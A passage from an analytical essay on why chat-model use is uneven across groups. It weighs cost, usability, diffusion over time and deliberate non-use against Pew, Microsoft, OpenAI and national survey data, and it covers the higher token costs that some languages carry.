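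Kirk and colleagues were right to put payment and interface together, because each can make the other matter more. Someone who words a question badly six times may lose only a few minutes with plenty of data and a paid account, but on a small prepaid bundle or a capped free account, they may use up their allowance before getting a useful answer. The allowance can run out sooner in some languages, because the same text takes more tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text).

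Easier ways of using a chat model can also cost more because they use more data. Teresa's niece solved the problem of the landlord's letter by photographing it. Unless the app shrinks it first, a phone photo is often about three megabytes, as much data as a thousand typed answers of 500 words. Teresa could send photos freely on the library's data plan, but if she had been paying for her own data bundle, she might well have gone back to typing with one finger.

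Better design can in turn save users money. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones where power and internet access are limited. A farmer who can call a number and ask a question aloud needs neither a smartphone nor a data bundle, and does not have to read the answer. Because such a service reduces both cost and difficulty, many farmers using it would not show which of the two had been keeping them away.

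The usage figures companies publish do not settle this either, because a national average cannot show whether a country's users are students in the capital or labourers in its villages. Partly for this reason, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, has asked AI companies to release statistics on the world's poorest people.

A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. Researchers could recruit people who rarely use chat models but would like to, and ask each person to name a few tasks they want done. One group would get a decent phone and free data, another lessons and a simpler interface, a third both, and a fourth neither. After some months, the researchers would count how many of the tasks people had finished. If the phone and data helped as much alone as with the lessons and simpler interface, material access was the main limit. If the lessons and simpler interface accounted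 for most of the improvement, the main limit was usability. If neither helped much alone but the two together did, the barriers were compounding. If even both together changed little, the chat model probably could not do what people needed, and a further group with paid accounts would show whether a better version could. The researchers would have to repeat the trial in several countries, because lessons may be enough for a retired teacher in Ohio but useless to someone in a village without power.

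## The view that the gaps close as use spreads

Optimists accept that richer, younger and better-educated people use chat models more, but they expect the difference to fade. Telephones, televisions and the internet also started with a privileged few and later reached almost everyone in rich countries. If chat models follow the same course, low use among retired people or in poor countries may only mean that these groups are adopting the technology later.

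### Why early gaps might be temporary

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, is the standard account of how new things spread. Rogers drew heavily on a study of farmers in Iowa, a few of whom planted hybrid seed corn in the late 1920s. Their neighbours watched the results, and by 1941 nearly all the farmers had switched. A graph of the total number of adopters over time looks like a stretched S, climbing slowly at first, quickly once most people know somebody who has tried the new thing, and slowly again when few are left to persuade. Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters "innovators" and the next 13.5% "early adopters", though writers on chat models usually call both groups "early adopters".

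He also listed five features that help an innovation spread: an advantage over what people already have, a fit with their habits, simplicity, the chance to try it cheaply, and results that others can see. Free chat models are simple to use and cost nothing to try. To find a tax form, Hargittai's participants needed to know how search engines and website menus worked, whereas someone using a chat model can ask for the form in a sentence. The results are less visible, because a neighbour's conversation with ChatGPT is much harder to see than a field of corn.

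Early users may also improve the product for everyone else. In *Lead Users* (1986), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, described people who have a need months or years before the rest of the market and would gain much from meeting it. He advised companies to study them because many others would later want the same solution. On this reasoning, the programmers and students who paid for chat models in 2023 and complained about the mistakes helped produce the better free version that a hospital cleaner can use today.

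The argument works only if early users' needs resemble those of later users. A programmer who asks for a model that handles longer documents may also help a carer with a thick folder of hospital letters. But the programmer's complaints will do little for Teresa, the hypothetical cleaner, who needs somebody to sit with her father. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, non-adopters put much more weight on physical tasks, which is a reason to doubt that today's heavy users are lead users for everybody.

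Benjamin Compaine argued in *The Digital Divide: Facing a Crisis or Creating a Myth?* (2001), a collection he edited, that computers and internet connections were quickly becoming cheaper and easier to use, that the gaps were already narrowing, and that governments should hesitate before spending heavily on a problem that was solving itself. He was largely right about who would get online in the United States, but less so about skills, as Hargittai's test showed a year later. Worldwide, 2 billion people are still offline a quarter of a century after the book appeared.

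### The gender gap has mostly closed

Pew Research Center found that 33% of American adults had used a chatbot in the summer of 2024. By February 2026 the figure was 49%, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Men's lead over women fell from 11 percentage points to 3 over the same period, with 50% of men and 47% of women now using chatbots. The earlier figures imply that about 39% of men and 28% of women had used one in 2024, so women's use rose by nearly 20 points and men's by about 11.

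Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the comparison is less exact. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. The 2026 figures are for people who say they "ever use" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so the true growth may be larger than 16 points. The change could also have narrowed the gender gap if more men than women had tried a chatbot and stopped. But it seems unlikely to explain the whole narrowing, because about 8% of all men, and no women, would have to be former users.

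OpenAI's own records also suggest that the gender gap has closed. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted users of personal accounts by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. Among active users with such names, about 80% had masculine ones in the first few months after the launch in November 2022, compared with 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people with feminine names are now more than half of these users.

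These figures pool the whole world, so a high share of women among users in some countries could hide a low share in others. They also leave out accounts that employers and schools provide, and other companies' chat models. Leaving out the other models matters because Pew found that equal shares of American men and women use ChatGPT, but men are more likely to use Gemini, Grok, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

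People also increasingly use ChatGPT outside work. The share of messages from personal accounts that concerned paid work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, but other messages grew eightfold, to 1.9 billion a day. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to existing users changing what they asked for, not to newcomers with different interests. This gives the optimists some support, because it suggests that existing users kept finding new uses for ChatGPT outside work.

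The same study found that ChatGPT use was growing relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries. But faster growth does not always narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues estimated use at 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries and 24% in high-income ones. If use doubled in low-income countries and rose by a fifth in high-income ones, the shares would be 1.4% and 28.8%, and the gap would grow from about 23 percentage points to about 27.

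### Three ways to measure a gap

Whether a gap is closing can depend on how one measures it. Suppose a village takes up chat models exactly as a nearby city does, but a year later. Adoption in both places follows a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve, on which the odds of being a user (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year, in this case two.

| | City | Village | Gap in points | City share ÷ village share | Odds ratio |
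|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.1% | 5.9% | 5.2 | 1.89 | 2 |
| After 3 years | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 1.50 | 2 |
| After 7 years | 94.1% | 88.9% | 5.2 | 1.06 | 2 |

The village is always one year behind, yet the gap in percentage points triples and then shrinks again, because the city reaches both the steep and the flat parts of the curve first. The ratio of the two shares falls throughout, since neither share can pass 100%. Someone could use the first three years of point gaps to argue that the village is being left behind, or the ratios to argue that it is catching up. The odds ratio, which divides the city's odds by the village's, stays at 2, so it is the best of the three measures for judging whether a group is catching up or just moving along the same curve.

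The view that the gaps close as use spreads assumes that everyone will eventually adopt the technology. That may be wrong for chat models, since six in ten American non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason for not using them.

Real American figures by age show the same pattern. The next table gives the shares from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*.

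| Year | Aged 18–29 | Aged 65+ | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 2024 | 43% | 6% | 37 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| 2025 | 58% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| 2026 | 61% | 19% | 42 | 3.2 | 6.7 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the gap grew by 19 points while the ratio fell. Allowing for rounding, which matters for a figure as small as 4%, the odds ratio hardly moved, so older people were neither catching up nor falling further behind. In 2026 all three measures fell. Pew changed the wording of the question that year, which may have held down the figure for young adults if many of them had tried ChatGPT and stopped. But the new wording can't easily explain why use among people over 65 nearly doubled. Even so, their figure of 19% is well below the 2023 figure for people under 30, so they remain more than three years behind.

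The evidence on income is less encouraging. In Pew's 2026 survey, 66% of upper-income adults and 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, a gap about eight times as large as the one between men and women. A single survey cannot show whether the income gap is closing.

### Rich and poor countries are not converging

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in the "Global North", roughly the rich industrial countries, and the "Global South", which covers most of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. Its 2025 figures are from *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and its early 2026 figures are from *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Thai news site RYT9 reported the latest figures in September 2026.

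| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

Most of the growth in the gap, which Microsoft describes as a widening divide, is what one would expect if the South were following the North's curve at a fixed distance. If the odds ratio had stayed at 1.97 while the North rose to 28.8%, the South would have reached 17.0%, and the gap would still have grown to 11.8 points. So about 2.0 of the 2.8 extra points come from the shape of the curve, and the remaining 0.8 from slower progress in the South.

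Still, that small remainder is evidence against the optimists' view. If the South were catching up, the odds ratio would have fallen, as it did between young and old Americans. The delay is also long, since the South gained 3.1 points in about a year and at that pace would need roughly two more years to reach the North's early 2025 level.

Individual countries can move much faster. Use in South Korea rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, which Microsoft credits to government policy, better performance in Korean, and a craze for turning photos into pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. But South Korea is in the Global North, so this growth widened the gap. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is a more hopeful example for poorer countries. Microsoft estimates that its use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, partly because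 it is free and partly because Chinese companies have promoted it there.

### How Microsoft arrives at its figures

Microsoft estimates AI use mainly from the activity of people on Windows computers who let it collect usage data, because no survey covers 147 economies every quarter. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They exclude people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month and calculate what share of the rest visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. They multiply that share by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet, then add an estimate for phones.

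Suppose that 40% of Windows users in a country visit AI sites and half of the population has a computer. Then 20% of the population uses AI on a computer. If phones and computers carry equal amounts of the country's web traffic, the method assumes that the share using AI on phones is also 20%. It also assumes that the two kinds of use are independent, so 4% (20% of 20%) do both, and the final estimate is 20% + 20% − 4% = 36%.

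The phone estimate is the weakest part, because Microsoft never observes AI use on phones. It assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as the rest of their web use. In a country where most people have only a phone, the estimate therefore depends on AI use by the minority with computers, who are likely to be better off and to work in offices. If people in poor countries are now starting to use chat models mainly on phones, Microsoft could miss much of the growth. This might help explain why Chatterji and colleagues found faster growth in poorer countries and Microsoft did not, although the two studies also cover different periods and products.

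Two other adjustments probably make the gap look smaller than it is. To avoid implausibly low results, the formula assumes that at least 10% of people in every country have a computer. If only 2% of people in a country had one, the estimate of AI use on computers there would be five times too high. And where few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the world average, which lowers the estimates for countries with high use. These adjustments affect the level of each estimate more than its change over time, as long as Microsoft makes them the same way each quarter.

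Other sources suggest that the levels are rough. Microsoft puts AI use among working-age Americans at 31.3% in early 2026, while Pew found that 61% of Americans aged 30 to 49 and 42% of those aged 50 to 64 used chatbots. For countries with too little data, Microsoft uses a regional average, which can give strange results. Dividing the East African average by Burundi's tiny online population implies that 55% of Burundians with internet access use AI, compared with 45% in France.

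Misra and colleagues' most optimistic finding excludes countries without usable data of their own. Among the 15 least connected countries with such data, AI users made up an average of 23% of people online, slightly more than the 20% elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle in these countries is getting online, not a lack of demand. If so, use should rise as connections spread.

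There are two reasons for caution. First, the 10% minimum raises the estimates most in countries with few computers, and Liu and colleagues found a far lower rate among internet users in low-income countries, though their web traffic figures covered only ChatGPT. Second, the people already online in a poorly connected country tend to be its richest and best educated, so those who connect next may be less able to use a chat model, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge.

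### Equal trying, unequal use

The main objection to the optimistic view is that all these trends are in the number of users, which can become equal while use remains very unequal. Someone who asks a chat model for one recipe and a lawyer who works with it all day each count as one user in Microsoft's figures.

American men and women are now almost equally likely to use chatbots, but more men (27%) than women (20%) use one every day. Among chatbot users, 54% of men and 43% of women are daily users. Men's odds of using chatbots at all are about 1.1 times women's, and their odds of daily use are about 1.5 times women's. More men (35%) than women (25%) also said that chatbots help their productivity.

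A similar difference appears by age. Only 6% of people aged 65 and over are very or extremely confident in using a chatbot, which is about a quarter of the chatbot users in that age group. Among adults under 30, about three in ten are that confident, or nearly half of users. Chatterji and colleagues found that graduates and people in well-paid professions were much more likely to use ChatGPT for work, where it may do more to raise their income.

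Gaps remain in both frequency of use and confidence, which are closer to the concerns of the second- and third-level divides than a count of users is. Frequent use is not always better, since a person who gets a clear answer about a pension once a year may gain more than one who chats every evening. OpenAI has warned against assuming that gaps by income, education and geography will close on their own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*.

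Rogers was less optimistic than those who use his adoption curve to argue that the gaps will close. In later editions of his book, he observed that the people who most need an innovation are often the last to adopt it, because they tend to have less money, less education and less contact with those who promote it. Promoters also prefer to spend their time on people who are easy to persuade. Chat models have followed this pattern so far. In Pew's 2026 survey, 20% of lower-income Americans had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income Americans.

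Rogers also noted that the first people to adopt a profitable innovation can earn windfall gains that are gone by the time others follow. A farmer with hybrid corn did best while most of his neighbours still had poor harvests and prices were high. A job applicant with a well-written letter has the biggest advantage while most other applicants are writing theirs without help. Late adopters may eventually have the same tool but miss the years when it was worth most.

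## The view that many non-users have chosen not to use chat models

The fourth view is that many non-users know roughly what chat models are and have decided not to use one. If their reasons are good, nobody needs to close the gap between them and users. The first three views instead treat non-use as a problem that better design, cheaper access or time will solve.

### When staying away is reasonable

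Learning to use a chat model well takes time, and people who have little use for one can sensibly decide not to learn. Suppose a retired man writes two formal letters a year, and a chat model would save him half an hour on each. If he needs three hours to learn to use it well, he will take three years to recover that time, provided the product hasn't changed by then. A neighbour who writes two such letters a day would recover it in three days, so learning makes sense for her.

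Distrust can be reasonable too. In the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues, 39.5% of the 1,533 users of generative AI said they had come across errors or biased answers, and another 24.3% were unsure whether they had. A few described answers about Italian law that cited nonexistent articles. The survey dates from the summer of 2025, and a decision to avoid chat models because of such errors can go out of date as the models improve. Concern about privacy is also reasonable, since companies store conversations and study them.

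Researchers in human-computer interaction long paid little attention to people's reasons for choosing not to use a technology. Satchell and Dourish, in *Beyond The User* (2009), argued that their field saw non-users only as potential users. They attributed this partly to the S-curve of adoption, on which anyone who has not yet adopted a technology is merely late. They also described a "morality of adoption", in which a good user adopts what the designers built and a person who declines is a problem to fix. One of their examples is a paper about a system for tracking people around a workplace. That paper discussed the privacy objections mainly as a threat to the project's success.

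Companies that sell chat models benefit when people attribute non-use to a lack of skills, because the remedy is then training, which the public often pays for and which brings the companies new customers. If non-users instead don't find the product worth using, the companies have to improve it or do without them. In a survey released by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT in 2026, 49.5% of people who had not used generative AI cited a lack of interest or need, according to DigitalToday. The official in charge responded by promising more work on people's AI skills and on building trust. Training may help people who want to learn, but it does little for those who see no use for the technology.

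However, knowing who benefits from a description doesn't tell us whether it is true, and companies and governments can benefit from the opposite description too. A company that regards non-use as a lifestyle choice has no reason to shorten its model's answers or support another language, and a government that takes the same view can avoid paying for phones and lessons.

### Four kinds of non-user

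The best-known classification of non-users comes from research on the early web. *They Came, They Surfed, They Went Back to the Beach* (Wyatt, Thomas and Terranova, 2002) distinguished four kinds by whether they had ever used the internet and whether they stayed off it by choice.

| | Never used it | Used it and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| By choice | Resisters | Rejecters |
| Not by choice | Excluded | Expelled |

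A translator who refuses to open a chat model because companies trained it on her work without paying her is a resister. A student who stops using one because he notices he is learning less is a rejecter. A villager without a phone is excluded, and a graduate whose university account has lapsed is expelled. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT expelled users across the country. Savoldi and colleagues cite research showing that programmers there produced less until they found ways around the ban.

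The table is harder to apply to someone who tries a chat model three times, gets a long and confusing answer each time, and gives up. She decided to stop, so she looks like a rejecter, but a better design might have kept her, so she also looks expelled. The four types therefore help to separate causes only after somebody has found them.

Many non-users also get some of the benefit through other people. Pew Research Center (2003) found that 20% of Americans who did not use the internet lived with family members who went online. Some of these "net evaders" had relatives send their emails and search the web for them, while others were proud to stay offline. Satchell and Dourish use the term "displacement" for using a technology through someone else, as when the owner of a village's only telephone passes on messages for everyone else. Teresa, the hypothetical cleaner, was still a non-user when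 she learned the deadline in her landlord's letter from her niece, who had photographed it and asked a chat model. Such help depends on how reliable the helper is, and Teresa may not want her niece to read every letter.

Satchell and Dourish list six forms of non-use: displacement, late adoption, active resistance, disenchantment (a grudging or partial use, often mixed with nostalgia), disenfranchisement and disinterest. They present the list as provisional. It draws on conversations and on projects designed for other purposes, so it cannot show how common each form is.

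In one of those projects, four people who wanted to stop smoking agreed to blog about it from their phones. None of them quit, and their blogging dropped sharply. A researcher who saw only the usage figures might have wrongly blamed the software, but one participant explained that they were still smoking and saw no reason to share that with the world.

People can also refuse a technology for some purposes and not others. Someone may ask a chat model for recipes every week but never tell it anything about her health. *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use* (Baumer, Burrell and colleagues, 2015), a later article that Dourish co-wrote, rejects the idea that use and non-use are opposites.

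### What non-users say

In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, Gottfried and colleagues asked the 51% who never used a chatbot to rate five possible reasons as major, minor or not a reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about how their personal information would be used for 54%, distrust of the answers' accuracy for 45%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29%. Only 3% gave fear of other people's judgement as a major reason. Of all non-users, 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who said "not at all likely".

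These answers support the view that many people have chosen not to use chat models, because the three most common reasons are opinions about the product. But if minor reasons are included, 83% of non-users cited lack of interest and 55% cited not knowing how, so at least 38% cited both. Some of them may never have learned because they weren't interested, while others may have lost interest because learning looked too hard. The survey data can't distinguish these two groups.

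The answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. Eurostat's figures for the European Union, which the next table compares with others, record people's main reason. The Spanish figures from INE, the national statistics office, add up to far more than 100%, so people could give several reasons. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also allowed several answers in *個人におけるAI利用* ("AI use by individuals", 2026), which compared Japan with three other countries, including the United States. *Generative AI*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), covered only internet users.

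| Non-users in | Source | No need or interest | Not knowing how | Privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Eurostat | 64% | 14% | 7% |
| Ireland | CSO | 54% | 20% | 19% |
| Spain | INE | 67% | 43% | 44% |
| Japan | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | 42% | 39% | 10% |
| United States | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | 48% | 19% | 20% |
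| United States | Gottfried and colleagues (major reasons) | 60% | 29% | 54% |

Lack of need or interest ranks first in every row, good evidence that it is the most common reason people give. The other two columns vary much more. Worry about privacy or security ranges from 20% to 54% within the United States alone, probably because Pew asked about it directly while the Japanese ministry put it in a list of nine reasons. In Ireland, 24% of women and 13% of men cited such worries, so caution rather than a lack of skill may partly explain women's lower use there.

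Two official surveys in South Korea disagree widely on how often non-users cite not knowing how to use generative AI. In the science ministry's survey of 50,750 people aged three and over, older non-users gave this reason more often than younger ones, at 25.3% of those in their sixties and 26.1% of those aged 70 and over. In the other survey, which Son reported for the same news site in 2026, not knowing how or finding it hard to learn was the most common reason, at 63.5%. That survey covered 4,324 people aged 18 to 72 who already used smartphones and the internet, so one would expect them to have less trouble than the population as a whole. The most likely explanation is the form of the question. Three other reasons in the second survey each drew about 59%, which suggests that people judged every reason separately instead of picking the one that mattered most.

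One of those three was cost. Neither Pew nor Eurostat offered it as a possible answer, so their results cannot show whether price keeps people away. Eurostat's answer options appear in EIGE's *Individuals*, a copy of the data kept by the EU's gender equality agency. The Japanese ministry did offer cost as an answer, and only 5.0% of non-users in Japan and 6.9% in the United States chose it, against 59.2% in the second Korean survey. The low figures match other American polls, but the Korean figure is a reason to keep the question open.

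Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, of whom 373 had not used a generative AI chatbot in the past year. They classed 40.5% of these non-users as having knowledge or skills barriers, meaning that they did not know chatbots existed or could not use them. The other 59.5% were "deliberate" non-users, who preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them. Most of the group with barriers (70.2%) said that help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them to start. Both groups wanted guarantees about privacy and reliability.

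The exact split probably does not hold for Italy as a whole. People chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging groups or in the press, and 69% of them were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population. Less educated people and those who are rarely online probably face more skill barriers, so the national share facing them may well be higher than 40%.

### Whether people who know more want it more

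If non-use came mainly from not knowing much about AI, people who knew more should be keener to use it. Savoldi and colleagues found a similar pattern among users. Those who had taken a course or taught themselves about AI used chatbots more for learning, creating content and finding ideas, but no more for looking up facts or for leisure. Training may lead people to more purposeful use, but the survey took place at one point in time, and people whose jobs already call for such tasks have more reason to get trained.

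Tests of what people actually know about AI suggest the opposite. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave people multiple-choice questions about how AI works and where companies use it. In most of the studies, people with lower scores were more willing to use AI. Lower-scoring undergraduates said they would rely more on a chat model for writing assignments, and lower-scoring online workers had used AI tools more often in the past six months. Before these studies, the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

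Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. To someone who doesn't know how a model works, a computer that writes a love poem may seem to have feelings, which inspires awe. Someone who knows about training data is less impressed. If so, the effect should depend on the task, and in their last study it did. Among 1,006 people, those with lower scores were more willing to let AI do tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece. People with higher scores were more willing to let it do tasks such as checking the facts in a news report.

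The effect is small. Students who scored one standard deviation (about 3.6 questions) below average rated their willingness roughly 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. Some of the effect may come from careless answers. Someone who clicks at random gets a low score and also seems to use AI a lot, because the average online worker reported using each tool less than "once or twice". But the result for students held when Tully and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

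These findings count against the idea that people stay away from chat models because nobody has explained them. But people with higher knowledge scores were less keen to use AI even though they thought it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less, so the findings do not show that well-informed people have concluded that the technology is overrated. Tully and colleagues measured knowledge without trying to change it, so their results do not show what effect lessons would have. Graduates use chat models more than other people do, perhaps because having work that suits a chat model matters more than finding it magical.

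Tully and colleagues suggest that companies selling to people who know little about AI may benefit from "promoting an aura of magic" around it, and that explaining the technology could reduce its appeal. They add that companies should not exploit such customers. A summary for marketers, the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), raises the question of where excitement ends and misleading people begins. On this evidence, a seller may profit from getting more people to use AI without helping them understand it.

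### When refusing becomes expensive

People can choose not to use a chat model only if they have another way to do the task. Kirk and colleagues worried that poorer people would have to rely on models while richer people kept their doctors and lawyers. If the agent for Teresa's building stopped answering the phone and dealt with tenants only through a chat model, she would become a user without wanting to. A richer tenant could still avoid the model by paying a solicitor to write to the agent.

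There is little direct evidence on how far this has happened. Tully and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer AI or a human to carry out various tasks, and those who knew less about AI leaned more towards it. This does not show that poorer people will welcome the substitution, because scores on the AI test were unrelated to income in the study of online workers. The choices were also hypothetical and had no prices attached. Someone who takes a free answer from a chat model instead of paying $300 for an hour with a lawyer may still prefer the lawyer.

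Researchers could offer people on different incomes a choice between a chat model and a human for help with the same problem. Some would pay the usual prices, and others would get either kind of help free. If poorer people chose the chat model mainly when they had to pay for the human, their use would reflect a lack of money rather than a preference.

### Telling a choice from a poor fit

"Not interested" is as hard to interpret as "no need". Someone who gives this answer may know what a chat model could do for her and have decided against it, or she may face an applicability barrier. Savoldi and colleagues' "deliberate" group of 222 Italians also contains both kinds of people, so it can be used as evidence of either free choice or badly aimed design. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that its members may be making "a considered response to a technology that does not serve their needs", and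 the same would follow from Zhou and colleagues' account.

The Japanese ministry asked people about using AI for each of 11 purposes. The possible answers included having no need to use AI for that purpose and not wanting to. The share with no need varied from 14.4% for understanding information to 36.7% for programming and data work, as one would expect if need depends on people's daily activities. The share who did not want to use AI varied less, from 10.0% to 17.2%. This would fit roughly one person in eight objecting to AI whatever the task, but one would have to check that the same people gave this answer each time. For managing daily life or work, 42% had not used AI but wanted to try it or would consider it under some conditions, so they had not made a settled choice about using it for that task.

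In Italy, 31.9% of deliberate non-users and 12.6% of those with knowledge or skills barriers said they had no interest at all in using a chatbot in future. People with no interest made up only about 24% of all non-users, so firm refusal was much less common than the word "deliberate" suggests. Still, people can say they might use a better product some day without committing to anything.

Watching what people do would be more convincing. A researcher could extend the test with a practised helper to someone who declines to try a chat model. The helper would use the model to do a task she names while she watches. If the model succeeds and she starts using it, she probably hadn't known what it could do or how to get it to do it. If she still declines after seeing it succeed, she has made a choice that others should respect. The researcher would need to return some months later, because people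 may agree to try something out of politeness and then drop it.

A slower test is to follow the same people over time. Pew surveyed a standing panel, so it could ask those who said "not at all likely" again in 2027. Its early research on the internet suggests that many will have changed their minds. Pew reported then that only 40% of non-users believed they would go online, and it doubted that universal access was feasible in the near future. Most Americans have since gone online, though some had little choice once employers, banks and government offices moved their services there. A follow-up survey should therefore ask new users whether they started by choice or because they had to.

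The four views differ on several questions of fact. Do chat models serve some people worse because of their language, schooling, age or disability, and does that keep those people from using them? Does training on early users' data make models worse at what other people need? How much would use rise if people got a phone and free data but no lessons, or lessons but no phone? Do people who start late eventually gain as much as early users, or do they only become as likely to use a chat model? How many uninterested people would stay uninterested after watching a chat model do a task they had chosen?

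## Whether chat models work worse in some languages, and whether that keeps people away

Two people using the same chat model, on the same phone and for the same price, can get answers of different quality because one writes in English and the other in Khmer. By 2026, the best models had nearly closed this gap on many tests and in many languages, but not in those with the least text online. It is much harder to tell how many people avoid chat models because of their language.

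### Why quality varies by language

A model learns a language mainly from text on the web, where a language's presence depends more on its speakers' wealth than on their number. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers in poorer countries have few. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use for training. Tamil, with about 85 million speakers, makes up 0.049% of the pages, and Icelandic, with about 370,000, makes up 0.038%. The software that sorts pages by language probably misses some in non-Latin scripts, but it would have to miss more than 99% of the Tamil pages for Tamil to have as many pages per speaker as Icelandic.

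Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate the same 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three models then judged how much of the original meaning remained. Translation quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of the web text in Common Crawl. An increase in share from 0.001% to 0.01% is therefore associated with about the same improvement as an increase from 0.1% to 1%. If more text causes the improvement, a modest amount could considerably help the languages with the least text.

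Developers can partly make up for scarce text by investing in a language later in training. Burkert and colleagues report that every major lab trains and tests its models specifically in Arabic and Korean, which have smaller shares of Common Crawl than Czech and Indonesian. This work requires native speakers to write examples and rate answers. Only about 170,000 people speak Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, so a company has few potential raters. Another model can sometimes replace human raters, but models judge text least consistently in low-resource languages, where human raters are hardest to find. For this reason, Burkert and colleagues asked their three judges to compare English text only with other English text.

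Benchmarks can hide the resulting weaknesses. Most multilingual benchmarks are translated from English tests, so a model can score well by reproducing facts about chemistry or history even if it writes the language badly. Burkert and colleagues instead hired linguists to write sentences in 30 languages, half of them with a grammatical error, and tested whether models could identify the wrong ones. The best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one sample item, four of five models marked a Khmer sentence as correct although it used the wrong counting word for clothes. The results show that a model can pass translated exams and still miss errors that a careful native speaker would catch. They do not show how often models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the linguists deliberately kept sentences that several models had misjudged.

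### How tokenizers raise costs and use up working space

Before a model reads a message, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 to 260,000. Developers usually build the list by starting with bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Most samples are mainly English, so common English words become single tokens. A word in a rarer script may stay split into many fragments, some smaller than a letter.

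In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another (Somide 2026, *The African Language Tax*). That same year, Ahia and colleagues showed that speakers of languages requiring more tokens pay more for the same service, because companies charge software developers by the token.

In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured how many tokens the languages of India take relative to English, using 2,009 sentences that professional translators had matched with English ones. They also calculated the cost of a hypothetical customer helpline that handles 100,000 chats a month on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In English, the model reads 800 tokens and writes 400 in each chat. At $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the helpline costs $600 a month. In Odia, the main language of the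 state of Odisha, the same chats take about five times as many tokens and cost about $3,000.

The extra tokens also use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. The average test sentence took 26 tokens in English and about 131 in Odia, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 4,900 such sentences in English but only about 980 in Odia. As a result, the early messages in a long conversation drop out much sooner in Odia. Replies in Odia also take about five times as long to appear if the model writes tokens at the same speed.

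The next table shows how many tokens each language takes for every token of English. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 105B | Monthly cost of the helpline on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 1 | $600 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 | $940 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 | $1,170 |
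| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 | $1,190 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 | $1,090 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | $3,010 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 | $8,230 |

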